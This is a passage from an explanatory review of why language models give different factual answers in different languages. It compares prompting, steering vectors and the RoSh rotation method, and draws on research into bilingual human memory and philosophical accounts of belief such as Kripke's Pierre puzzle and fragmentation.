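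Choosing a language also made answers on CLIKE more consistent. With a single attempt, agreement between languages rose from 49.8% to 70.8%. The accuracy-stratified test predicts 66.4% from the gain in accuracy alone, which leaves about 4 of the 21 points unexplained, compared with 6 when the model tried many languages. Reasoning in the question's language raised agreement to only 58.5%, less than 2 points above what its own accuracy gain predicts. The published test doesn't cover prompts that go through English or consider the fact's origin, so it can't show which prompt makes answers most consistent.

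### Steering English answers towards another language

Manev instead tried to make Gemma 3 12B's answers to English questions match its answers in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. He chose subjects on which the model's answers differed between languages, and compared changing the prompt with changing the model's activations.

The prompt told the model to take the perspective of someone from the target language's population. The other method, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of answers, one that the model prefers in English and one that it prefers in the target language. It takes the average difference between the activations for the two and adds a multiple of it while the model answers a new question:

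v = average of (h_target − h_English)

h′ = h + m × v

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and m sets its strength. To find good settings, Manev tried 15 strengths at each of the model's 48 layers, or 720 combinations, for each language and each way of building the pairs.

The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the English answers and those in the target language, where 0 means identical frequencies. These results use every pair of differing answers, which gave the most reliable changes.

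| Target language | Unchanged model | Persona prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| German | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The prompt did slightly better in all three languages and needed no search. For Spanish, neither change was statistically significant. Both methods left most of the original distance.

Steering also had worse side effects when Manev tested it on ordinary facts that hadn't needed correcting. In one of the worst cases, the Bulgarian vector worsened the answers about 182 subjects and improved those about 36, while a Spanish vector worsened 234 and improved 58. The persona prompt hardly changed these answers. A small trained add-on to the model, included for comparison, was also safe on ordinary facts.

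The persona prompt had a much broader effect on questions about customs and everyday choices. The unchanged model chose the option typical of the target culture 33% of the time. The prompt raised this to 86%, while steering left it at 33%. Manev takes this as evidence that the model already contains the other perspective and that part of the inconsistency comes from which perspective it selects. But the prompt specifies which perspective to take, so much of the 86% may just reflect the model following instructions. The prompt also changes answers that an English-speaking user may not want changed.

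Closer agreement with the model's Bulgarian answers is not necessarily an improvement, because a method that matched them perfectly would also copy their mistakes into English. This matters less for facts with more than one valid answer, and Manev chose many of these. Correctness also wasn't his main measure. Personas can also increase disagreement, as the citizen persona did in Li and colleagues' study of territorial disputes.

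### Bypassing the last layers

Other methods try to bring weaker languages closer to English. The linear shortcut in *Lost in Multilinguality* skips the last layers and uses a linear transformation to carry an earlier activation towards the output. It takes little compute, but it helped LLaMA2-7B almost as much in English as in other languages, so it did little to close the gap between them. The vectors that Lu and colleagues added to Llama-3.2-3B gave larger gains.

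### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a small network whose encoder turns an activation into another vector, usually a shorter one, and whose decoder turns that vector back into an activation. In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one on TED talk transcripts in several languages so that translations of the same text would have similar encoded vectors. They used this shared space to reduce social bias in the multilingual model Aya Expanse, because bias removal carried over poorly between languages when they applied it to the raw activations.

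Ghorbanpour, Fierro and colleagues applied the idea to facts in August 2026. According to *Fair Fact-Checking*, their method, latent-space intervention, trains autoencoders for individual layers and changes the activations in the shared space while the model answers. On KLAR, it raised agreement with English by an average of 1.0 points and accuracy by 0.4 across three models with about 8 billion parameters each, though accuracy fell slightly in Aya. For Qwen3-8B, one of the three, their best result came from a mean shift, a simpler correction that moves a language's average activation towards that of English.

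### Rotating activations towards English

*Fair Fact-Checking* introduces RoSh, short for rotation and shift. The method is based on the hypothesis that models often represent whether a claim is true but arrange this information differently in each language, so the output layer, which works best with the English arrangement, misses some of it.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the output layer uses the first, where a high value means "true". The table adapts the paper's example.

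| Claim | English activation | Arabic activation | Arabic, minus its average (5, 5) | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | (4, 7) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| True | (2, −1) | (6, 7) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| False | (−2, 1) | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 1) |
| False | (−2, −1) | (6, 3) | (1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

In Arabic, the second number separates true claims from false ones perfectly, but the first is 4 or 6 for both, so the output layer can't separate them. Subtracting the average from the Arabic activations and rotating them 90 degrees gives the English activations.

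Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the correction has the same form:

h′ = (h − μ_ℓ) R + μ_en

Here μ_ℓ and μ_en are the average activations in language ℓ and in English. To find R, the researchers collect activations for the same claims in both languages, subtract the averages and arrange the results as the rows of two matrices, A and B. R is the orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings AR closest to B:

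AᵀB = U Σ Vᵀ, R = U Vᵀ

The first equation is a singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, so finding R takes no training. Because R preserves all distances and can be reversed, it neither adds nor removes information. If the model's answers improve, the activations must already have contained information that the output layer wasn't using.

### A probe for truth

The researchers tested eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages. Each model answered TRUE or FALSE, and its score for a claim was the difference between the logits of the two answers. They compared this score with a probe trained on an intermediate layer's activations to predict whether a claim was true.

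The table gives the AUROC for separating true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| | Model's own answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models, English | 0.870 | 0.935 |
| Eight models, other languages | 0.823 | 0.910 |
| Llama-3B, Arabic | 0.523 | 0.871 |

The researchers divide the average gap of 0.046 between English and the other languages into two parts. About 0.026 also appears in the probe's scores, so they attribute it to weaker representations. The other 0.021 arises because the output layer's scores are further below the probe's in other languages than in English.

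The probe alone is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because it learned from claims labelled true or false and may have picked up regularities that the model doesn't use as knowledge. For example, some names may appear more often in true claims than false ones, and the early version of the PolyFact test had a similar problem. RoSh's rotation uses no such labels, so if it improves the model's own answers, that is better evidence.

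### What the rotation repairs

RoSh raised the average AUROC outside English from 0.823 to 0.859, close to the English figure. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.7%. When a model judged a claim correctly in English, it also judged it correctly in another language 87.7% of the time, up from 84.3%.

The largest gains were in the two smallest models. Llama-3B's AUROC in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841, and Mistral-7B's in Portuguese rose from 0.646 to 0.896. In the five models with 24 billion parameters or more, the average gain was only 0.010 to 0.018, partly because their scores in most languages were already close to their English scores. Some large gaps remained. For example, DeepSeek-67B's AUROC in Arabic rose only from 0.642 to 0.658.

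Several controls support the explanation. When the researchers paired each claim with the wrong English claim before computing the rotation, AUROC fell to 0.621, compared with 0.820 for the unchanged models in the same comparison. An unrestricted linear map, which can stretch or delete directions, scored 0.786. An earlier version of the method added a single steering vector, but it failed the mismatched-claim test in four of six models and the researchers abandoned it.

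They also compared RoSh with the autoencoder method on KLAR. The table shows gains in percentage points.

| Model | Autoencoder method, accuracy | Autoencoder method, agreement with English | RoSh, accuracy | RoSh, agreement with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.74 | +0.74 | +4.64 | +4.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.84 | +1.98 | +6.15 | +6.07 |
| Aya 8B | −0.27 | +0.34 | +6.09 | +5.57 |

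RoSh's developers ran their own method and took the other figures from the paper by Ghorbanpour and colleagues. The two studies split the data differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large.

The main experiment in *Fair Fact-Checking* covers a narrow range of facts. All 1,500 claims come from BMLAMA's sentence templates, and nearly three quarters are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages, although the abstract describes a mix of encyclopedic facts and fact-checked news. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show whether RoSh works for open-ended answers or for models that reason before answering.

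### Cost, access and accuracy

Only the prompting methods work with commercial models whose weights are secret. The other methods require running the model and preparing a correction for each language.

| Method | Needs access to activations | Preparation | Extra work per question | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a language | No | A prompt | A longer reply | Accuracy and agreement |
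| Combining attempts in many languages | No | Prompts and a way to choose the answer | About a dozen replies | Accuracy and agreement |
| Persona prompt | No | A prompt | A few more words | Agreement with one chosen language |
| Steering vector | Yes | Pairs of differing answers and a search for settings | One vector addition | Agreement with one chosen language, with harm to other answers |
| RoSh | Yes | 750 translated claims, labelled true or false to choose the layers | Up to three matrix multiplications | Accuracy and agreement |

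Among the methods that improved accuracy, RoSh adds the least computation because it changes activations at no more than three layers and only at the position where the answer begins. For a company that serves millions of short classification requests from an open model, this saving could justify the effort of preparing the translations. A prompt is better for a chatbot that writes long answers to unpredictable questions.

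The methods also differ in which facts they can recover. RoSh uses English as the standard and leaves English answers unchanged, so it can't help an English speaker with a fact that the model knows only in Spanish. A prompt that lets the model choose Spanish can recover that fact.

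## Language-dependent memory in bilingual people

Bilingual people also remember some things more easily in one language than in the other. Psychologists explain this with encoding specificity, the principle that people remember something better when the circumstances resemble those in which they learned it (Tulving and Thomson, 1973). In a 1975 experiment by Godden and Baddeley, for example, divers who had learned lists of words underwater remembered them better underwater. *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism* (Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that language can be one of these circumstances. Viorica Marian, one of its authors, ran many of the experiments it discusses.

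In the 1950s, linguists distinguished between compound and coordinate bilinguals. A compound bilingual attaches the words of both languages, such as "dog" and "perro", to a single concept. A coordinate bilingual has a separate concept for each word, perhaps from learning one language at home and the other abroad. This distinction resembles the one between shared and separate storage in models.

Language-dependent memory could arise from separate stores for each language or from a single shared store. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues describe a theory in which each language provides its own verbal route to a memory, and a person recalls the memory more easily in the language with the stronger route. A similar ambiguity arises in language models, because two languages can use the same weights for recall but reach them through different keys.

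The psychologists didn't test language models, so any parallel between models and their participants is an interpretation.

### Different memories come to mind

In *Language-Dependent Memory*, Marian (1999) interviewed 20 Cornell students who spoke Russian and English and had moved to the United States at an average age of 14. Each student heard eight prompt words, such as "summer" or "doctor", in a Russian interview and eight others in an English one. For each word, they described the first event from their own life that came to mind. Marian told them she was studying storytelling so they wouldn't guess the experiment was about memory. Afterwards, they said which language they had been speaking or hearing at the time of each event.

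In the Russian interviews, the students recalled an average of 5.2 events from Russian-speaking settings and 1.3 from English-speaking ones. In the English interviews, the averages were 2.9 and 3.4. Events from settings where people spoke both languages came up about equally often in both interviews.

In a second experiment with 24 students, Marian gave half the prompt words in each interview in the other language. The table shows how many events from English-speaking settings the students recalled in response to 96 prompts of each type.

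| | Russian prompt word | English prompt word |
|---|---|---|
| Interview in Russian | 10 | 17 |
| Interview in English | 27 | 37 |

*Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories* (Marian and Neisser, 2000) reports two experiments with the same design and the same pattern of results. The language of the conversation and the language of the single cue word both affected recall, and the language of the conversation had the stronger effect.

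According to Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, other researchers have replicated the effect with Polish–Danish, Japanese–English, Spanish–English and Danish–English bilinguals. In *The language dependent recall effect influences the number of items recalled*, Kanaya, Pezdek and Marsh (2015) report that language also affects how many details people recall. They asked 39 Spanish–English bilinguals to write down one childhood memory and one recent one.

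Not every study has found the effect. Marian cites a 1997 study by Schrauf and Rubin in which older Spanish–English bilinguals recalled events from about the same average age in both languages (39.8 years in Spanish and 40.6 in English). She points out that they had used both languages for almost 40 years after immigrating, so their age at the time of an event is weak evidence of which language they were speaking.

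### Different answers to the same question

Memories of one's own life have no single correct answer, so questions about general knowledge allow a closer comparison with models. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues describe such an experiment by Marian and Kaushanskaya (2007) with Mandarin–English bilinguals. For one question, participants had to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance. The Statue of Liberty and the Statue of Mao are both correct answers, but participants were more likely to name the first when asked in English and the second when asked in Mandarin.

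The 20 participants had grown up speaking Mandarin and had lived in an English-speaking country for five and a half years on average. Some questions had two expected answers, one usually learned in Mandarin and the other in English. Others asked for four examples of something, such as lakes or famous actors. The table shows how often participants gave answers they had learned in each language.

| Type of question | Language in which they learned the answer | Asked in Mandarin (%) | Asked in English (%) |
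|---|---|---|---|
| Two expected answers | Mandarin | 72 | 49 |
| Two expected answers | English | 28 | 51 |
| Four examples | Mandarin | 76 | 45 |
| Four examples | English | 16 | 41 |

For questions with two expected answers, the figures add up to 100% in each language, so changing the language affected which answer participants chose but did not leave more questions unanswered.

Models show a similar effect. On Manev's measure, the distance between 72% and 49% is about 0.20, within the range of 0.13 to 0.28 he found between pairs of languages. The resemblance is rough, because the human figure pools people and questions, and the experimenters chose questions that had a different answer in each language.

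The human experiment also couldn't separate language from culture, because participants had learned nearly all their Mandarin answers in a Chinese cultural setting and their English ones in an American one. The two are easier to separate in a model. Manev's persona prompt, for example, shifted a model's answers towards another culture while the questions stayed in English. Some apparent effects of language may therefore come from the perspective that the language suggests.

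### A known answer comes more slowly

A change of language can also delay an answer without changing it. In the experiment with Mandarin speakers, some questions, such as what the capital of Sichuan is, had only one correct answer. When participants had learned the answer to such a question in Mandarin, they took an average of 3.7 seconds to recall it if asked in Mandarin and 5.6 seconds if asked in English. This difference was statistically significant in a separate analysis of these questions, but not in the stricter analysis that covered all types of question.

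In *Language and number*, Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) found a delay for newly learned facts. They taught eight Russian–English bilingual students an invented history lesson in one language and an invented geography lesson in the other. The students went through each lesson six times in each of three sessions, then answered questions about both lessons in both languages. In one lesson, a band of farmers had met in a cave almost 430 years ago. The students had to choose between 430 and 480 years, and between a cave and a house.

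The students answered questions about large exact numbers faster in the language of the lesson, whether that was Russian or English. Questions about objects, such as the cave, took equally long in both languages. Accuracy was high throughout. When asked for an invented date in the other language, the students couldn't have calculated it, so they must have used what they had learned in the lesson. Spelke and Tsivkin suggest that they either retrieved the number in the language of the lesson and translated it, or had also stored it in a form that didn't depend on language.

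Another of their experiments, on arithmetic, makes it unlikely that the delay came from a lack of practice with the number words. Eight students learned to add particular numbers, such as 54 and 48, in one language. They also practiced some of these numbers in different problems in the other language, but this didn't make them any faster when the language changed. They estimated cube roots equally fast in both languages, so the delay affected exact answers but not approximate ones.

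With eight participants per experiment, Spelke and Tsivkin could easily have missed a small delay in answering questions about objects. When the language changed, the students were slower to answer questions about directions, times of day and seasons, as well as large numbers.

Models show almost the reverse pattern for numbers, since the edits by Ifergan and colleagues spread better for years than for names. The notation may explain the difference, because Spelke and Tsivkin wrote all their numbers as words instead of digits. Spelke's own experience suggests that digits help people too. To tell American friends her telephone number in France, she had to say it in French, picture the numerals and read them off in English. Researchers could test this explanation by giving a model invented dates written as words in one language and asking for them in another.

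A model that answers without thinking has no close equivalent of a human delay, because it does the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is. A model that thinks first can spend more tokens on a harder question, and the models that Bajpai and colleagues tested did reason for longer in target languages. Spelke and Tsivkin's students also had time to work out their answers. If they had been given only one second, they might have gotten some of the questions they answered slowly wrong.

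### The answer doesn't come at all

The evidence that people cannot recall a fact in their other language is weaker. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues offer examples from their own lives. One of them, who grew up speaking Romanian, easily recalls a childhood telephone number in Romanian but struggles to give it in English. Another learned the multiplication table in Spanish and cannot recall it in English. Marian describes a child who learned a French song on holiday, couldn't remember it after returning to the United States, and remembered it easily once surrounded by French again.

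Of the human tests, the single-answer questions for Mandarin speakers are the most similar to ECLeKTic, and changing the language had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. Participants might have learned well-known facts about the United States in Chinese before they emigrated, which is the same problem Goldman and colleagues had, so the experimenters chose mostly local facts for the English questions, such as the name of a Chicago train line. With 20 participants and eight single-answer questions in each language, the test could have missed a moderate loss, but it gives no sign of a drop as large as GPT-4o's on ECLeKTic, which was about a third.

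Experiments have found that bilingual people can remember material less accurately when tested in a different language from the one they learned it in. According to a summary by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, Marian and Fausey (2006) taught English–Spanish bilinguals about biology, chemistry, history and mythology in one language, then tested them in either the same language or the other. Participants gave more correct answers when the languages matched, but only if they were about equally proficient in both. Bilgin and colleagues (2023) found that Turkish–English students highly proficient in both languages also remembered stories better when they read and recalled them in the same language.

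Fernandez-Duque and colleagues conclude that for people who are much weaker in one language, the difficulty of being tested in that language outweighs any benefit from matching the language of learning. Models showed a similar pattern in the regression by Bandarkar and colleagues, where reading ability significantly predicted accuracy but a match with the source language did not.

Lower accuracy on a single test doesn't show that a person or model can't retrieve a memory. Piratla and colleagues addressed this by sampling a model's answers repeatedly. This is harder with a person, who will remember the earlier answer, so a hint is more practical. If a student who can't recall a fact in English succeeds after being told that the lesson was in Spanish, the fact was probably in memory, although such a hint can also help people and models guess.

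### Where the comparison fails

A person can notice a wrong answer and correct it. Marian describes a woman who had lived in the United States for over a decade and, when asked for her apartment number in her native language, gave the number of her old flat in her home country. She corrected herself at once and said the language of the question had brought the old number to mind. A model that answers a question in German in one conversation and in Hindi in another usually has no record of its first answer, so it can't detect a conflict between the two.

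People also translate deliberately when they can't recall an answer, as Spelke did with her telephone number. Models can do something similar when a prompt tells them to choose a language or when they reason in English before answering. People and models therefore differ less in this respect than they did when models could only answer directly.

For many bilingual people, each language is associated with a period of life. The events that students in Marian's first experiment recalled in Russian had happened at an average age of 13, and those they recalled in English at 16. A Russian word could remind them of a place, a school or their grandparents, as well as other Russian words. *Internal languages of retrieval* (2000) concludes that the language of some personal memories depends on the setting in which they formed and remains stable over time. It also distinguishes these from memories that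 consist of images or concepts and have no particular language.

Immigration itself may affect what people remember, though the findings conflict. Marian's students recalled fewer events from the period just after they moved, while the immigrants in *Immigration, language proficiency, and autobiographical memories* reported more memories of events around the time of immigration. A model has no personal history, so any link it forms between a language and a fact comes from its training text. Its developers may add a language late in training, as in the Persian experiment, but they often mix languages from the start.

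The human experiments also provide little evidence about contradictions. The Statue of Liberty and the Statue of Mao were both valid answers to the same question, whereas GPT-4 contradicted itself by assigning Crimea to Russia in Russian and to Ukraine in Ukrainian. Participants in the general-knowledge experiment received each question in only one language, so the results could not show whether anyone contradicted themselves. In everyday life, bilingual people seldom assert a fact in one language and deny it in the other unless, like Saul Kripke's fictional Pierre, they don't realise that two names refer to the same city.

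## What divergent answers say about what a model believes

Suppose a model answers in German that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt, and in Hindi that he doesn't. The model may believe the German claim and fail to retrieve it in Hindi. It may believe both claims, hold a separate belief for each language, or have no belief about the matter. All four descriptions fit the two answers, so choosing among them requires both a view of what belief is and more facts about the model.

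### Kripke's puzzle

The best-known human version of this problem is Saul Kripke's story of Pierre, in *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979). Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears that a city called Londres is beautiful and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without translating from French. He says "London is not pretty", but he still thinks Londres is, because he takes it for a different city.

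Two premises lead from what Pierre says to what he believes:

- Disquotation: if a normal speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence, the speaker believes what it states.
- Translation: if a sentence is true in one language, its translation is true in the other.

"Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true in French by disquotation, so by translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty. His English sentence shows that he also believes London is not pretty. He therefore seems to contradict himself, but he could be a brilliant logician and still not notice, because he can't work out by logic alone that "Londres" and "London" refer to the same city.

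Kripke finds no better description. Pierre can't have lost his French belief, because he still repeats everything he said in France. He can't lack the English one either, because he knows what his neighbours know and says what they say. Kripke imagines an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's French memories. Pierre would then be exactly like his neighbours, so he would believe, as they do, that London is not pretty. Losing memories can't give him a new belief, so he must have had this one before the shock. The claim that he has neither belief faces both objections.

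A stronger form of disquotation makes us contradict ourselves in describing Pierre's beliefs, rather than just attribute contradictory beliefs to him. It holds that speakers who aren't hiding their views are disposed to assent to a sentence if and only if they believe it. Suppose Pierre still calls London pretty in French, but in English he has no opinion and merely declines to call it pretty. The principle then implies both that he believes London is pretty, because of his French answer, and that he doesn't, because of his English one.

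Philosophers disagree about which assumption to give up. Nagasawa (2008), in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle*, blames disquotation, because Kripke's Paderewski example creates the same puzzle within one language. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that nobody has a principled reason to ascribe either belief to Pierre. According to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, David Lewis accepted both reports about Pierre as true but denied that Pierre believes either the proposition that London is pretty or the proposition that it is not.

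### Which premise fails for a model

If translating a question changes its meaning, different answers to the two versions may both be correct. Explaining such differences doesn't require a theory of belief.

Disquotation is the more doubtful premise when applied to a model. Its qualifications exclude speakers who misuse words, speak carelessly or don't mean what they say. A model that is weak in Hindi may not use a Hindi sentence in the normal way. A single answer sampled without any prior reasoning hardly counts as assent on reflection. Sincerity is the hardest condition to check, because checking it requires some way of knowing what the model believes other than its answers.

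The model that read the Japanese spelling of Preconsa as "Prikon" closely resembled Pierre, since it failed to connect two names for one company. The same explanation probably doesn't apply to GPT-4's conflicting answers about Crimea, because Crimea's names in Russian and Ukrainian are well known and nearly identical.

### One belief with blocked access

On this view, storing a fact in a usable form is enough for believing it. The model has stored the fact about Meister this way but fails to retrieve it in Hindi, so disquotation, or inferring what the model believes from what it says, fails only in Hindi.

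People have similar failures within one language. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes a man called Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't produce it, though he insists he knows it. The paper's other example is whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people struggle to answer, although they have known how to spell "dreamt" for years.

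The comparison with Jack is imperfect because he gives no answer, while the model gives a wrong one. Blocked access explains why Meister's name is missing from the Hindi answer, but not why another name appears. The model could be guessing if the name varies between attempts, but if the same wrong name appears every time, the model seems to have stored something that favours that name.

Elga and Rayo also object to describing Jack as simply believing or not believing that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H. If he believes it, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither.

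### A separate belief for each language

Their alternative is to specify which information a person can use under which conditions, in what they call an access table. A table for the model could look like this:

| Condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Question in German | Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt |
| Question in Hindi | Another actor usually dubs Brad Pitt |

Philosophers call this state of mind fragmented. Elga and Rayo build on Lewis (1982) and Stalnaker (1984), who explained some failures of reasoning by dividing a person's beliefs into separate states. In an example adapted from Lewis, Andy treats Charing Cross Road as running east–west when he walks to Leicester Square, and as running north–south when he takes the train. Elga and Rayo also cite Egan's (2008) suggestion that, in practice, creatures may need fragmentation if their perception is fallible but produces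 beliefs immediately.

The main argument for access tables is that they allow better predictions. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless one. A second witness picks thin, beardless men but helps draw a fat, bearded one. "Believes both" describes the two witnesses equally well, so we can't use it to predict which of them will pick a bearded man. It also doesn't distinguish a model that names Meister only in German from one that names him only in Hindi.

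The rows can also contain probabilities. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga represent one mind by a family of probability functions, each tied to a particular kind of choice. This representation suits a model that gives Meister a probability of 55% in German and 45% in Italian. They argue that rationality requires ordinary people to do some reasoning that makes their states of mind more unified, so a fragmented state is understandable but not ideal.

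The difficulty is deciding what counts as a row. If every wording of a question had its own row, the table would list the model's answers without explaining them. Elga and Rayo accept this point and require rows broad enough to give a systematic description. mBERT changed its answer more often than not when the same question was reworded in one language, so dividing its beliefs by language would miss most of the variation. Language is a good way to divide a model's beliefs only if its answers are fairly stable within each language and differ between languages.

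Access tables also don't show how a model stores facts. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave the mechanism open, so two rows could come from two stores or from one store that Hindi questions fail to reach. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* treats fragmentation and representation processing as distinct explanations of limited access to information. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than another approach to such failures of reasoning, but calls it "a crude simplification".

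### In between believing and not believing

Having the right answer in one row may not be enough for belief. Elga and Rayo reject the rule that it is enough and favour an idea from Eric Schwitzgebel (2001), who associates each belief with a cluster of dispositions to act and react in ways that ordinary people consider typical of it. On his view, a person who has only some of these dispositions is in between believing and not believing.

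Schwitzgebel's example is Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that the races don't differ in intelligence. But her spontaneous reactions are systematically racist, and when she helps hire an office manager, the black applicants don't seem to her the most capable. Saying simply that she believes the races are equally intelligent, or that she doesn't, would be misleading. Calling her uncertain would also be wrong, because she shows no doubt when she argues.

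For the fact about Meister, the cluster would include naming him in every language the model handles well, picking him from a list and rejecting other actors. It would also include inferences, such as expecting Pitt to sound different in German if Meister retired. A model that does all this only in German would be in between believing the fact and not believing it.

Kripke anticipated this kind of reply. He grants that someone could describe Pierre's dispositions completely without paradox, but insists that this would not settle whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. A defender of in-between belief has to reply that there is nothing more to settle. That is easier to accept for a model than for Pierre, because people have no long-established practice of ascribing beliefs to models. But calling a model "in between" helps us predict its answers no better than saying it "believes both".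 The label becomes useful only when someone lists the dispositions and the conditions under which they appear, and that list is close to an access table.

### No belief at all

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. An economist can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings, and it is unclear that it would care about them. Researchers can, however, read and change a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, which marks a claim as true or false and helps determine the output. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

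- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right for claims the model should know about.
- Coherence: the marks are logically consistent and don't change when a sentence is reworded with the same meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the marks works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the marks in producing its output.

If a translation counts as a rewording, marking a claim true in German and false in Hindi is a failure of coherence. Some earlier probes failed a simpler test within English. Their accuracy was over 80% on a set of common facts, but fell to 40% to 60% after Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with negations. The probes had probably learned some other property that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

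Uniformity may also fail between languages if models arrange information about truth differently in each one, as the rotation method in *Fair Fact-Checking* assumes. Herrmann and Levinstein would count reading a reversed arrangement as a different method, but they allow that a good theory of where to look for the information could restore uniformity. A rotation that reliably aligns each language's arrangement with the English one would be part of such a theory.

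Herrmann and Levinstein don't conclude that models lack beliefs, but they think talk of belief would probably not be very useful if no representation meets the standards. They also reject the argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still came to track the truth in some areas.

A single pair of conflicting answers is weak support for the no-belief view. Herrmann and Levinstein apply their standards to a representation that covers many claims, so a disagreement about one voice actor hardly affects its overall coherence. They also don't expect perfect coherence from models, because people don't have it either. Showing that a model has no belief about Meister in particular would take other evidence, such as answers that vary widely in both languages.

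### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

The blocked-access view requires a model to have information that its answers don't show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define and measure such hidden knowledge within English. For each question they collect right and wrong answers, score them all, and compute

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

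K depends on the scoring method. An external method uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal method can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a significantly higher average K than every external method.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, they collected the model's most probable answer and 1,000 sampled answers, adding the reference answer if it was missing. The internal method scored answers with a linear probe trained on other questions. The three external methods used the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was true.

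The probe gave the highest K for every model and every kind of question. Its average relative advantage over the best external method was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions (7.2% by a stricter count), the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

Chance probably doesn't explain the 9%. The models produced no right answer for 56% of questions, so the probe succeeded on about one in six of these. A random ranking would match that only if the samples contained about five different wrong answers per question, and 1,000 samples probably contained many more. But the probe may partly be scoring how plausible an answer looks, for example by ranking real authors' names above invented ones.

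An example from Gemma shows what counts as knowledge under the definition. The model was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
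| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks Volvo Buses first, so Gemma has perfect knowledge of this fact by that measure. But the probe gives Volvo Buses a probability below one half, so it does not classify the answer as correct. A person who only thought Volvo Buses less unlikely than the alternatives would not normally be said to believe that it makes the bus.

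The probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. In the 9% of questions, the information had too little influence to produce the right answer even once. It may still help the model judge answers, since asking the model whether an answer was true was the best external method in every test. A researcher can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations that seem to mark a claim as true and checking whether the output changes. Gekhman and colleagues read the activations but did not change them, so their results are better evidence of stored information than of belief in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense.

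Their definition could extend to several languages because it averages K over all paraphrases of a question, although the experiment used only one wording. If translations count as paraphrases, a model with a K of 1 in German and 0.4 in Hindi averages 0.7. But K only measures knowledge of right answers, so it can't show whether the model believes the wrong name it gives in Hindi.

### Four kinds of evidence

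When a model answers correctly once the prompt names the source language, its earlier error is best described as blocked access, unless the hint merely helped it guess. Correct answers under Diskind and colleagues' origin strategy are stronger evidence of blocked access, because the model works out the source language itself.

When repeated sampling converges on the same answer in both languages, the model has one belief, held less firmly in one of them. Piratla and colleagues interpret most cross-lingual errors in large models this way. Suppose a model gives the right year 90% of the time in Hindi and 50% of the time in Hebrew, and no other year is as common. Its preferred answers agree, so Kripke's first contradiction doesn't arise. His second can still arise if belief is all or nothing. For example, if believing a claim means asserting it at least three quarters of the time, the model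 believes it in Hindi but not in Hebrew. Treating belief as a matter of degree avoids this contradiction, though the model's confidence still differs between the languages.

If an edit changes a model's German answer but not its Hindi one, the Hindi answer probably has its own basis in the weights, which is evidence that the model has separate beliefs in the two languages. In Kripke's similar case, an electric shock erases Pierre's French memories, and if he still calls London ugly, his English belief didn't depend on them. The comparison assumes that the edit removed the German fact, which is doubtful for ROME. ROME's English edits also fail to change the answer for some English wordings, so by the same reasoning a model could have separate beliefs for different wordings in one language.

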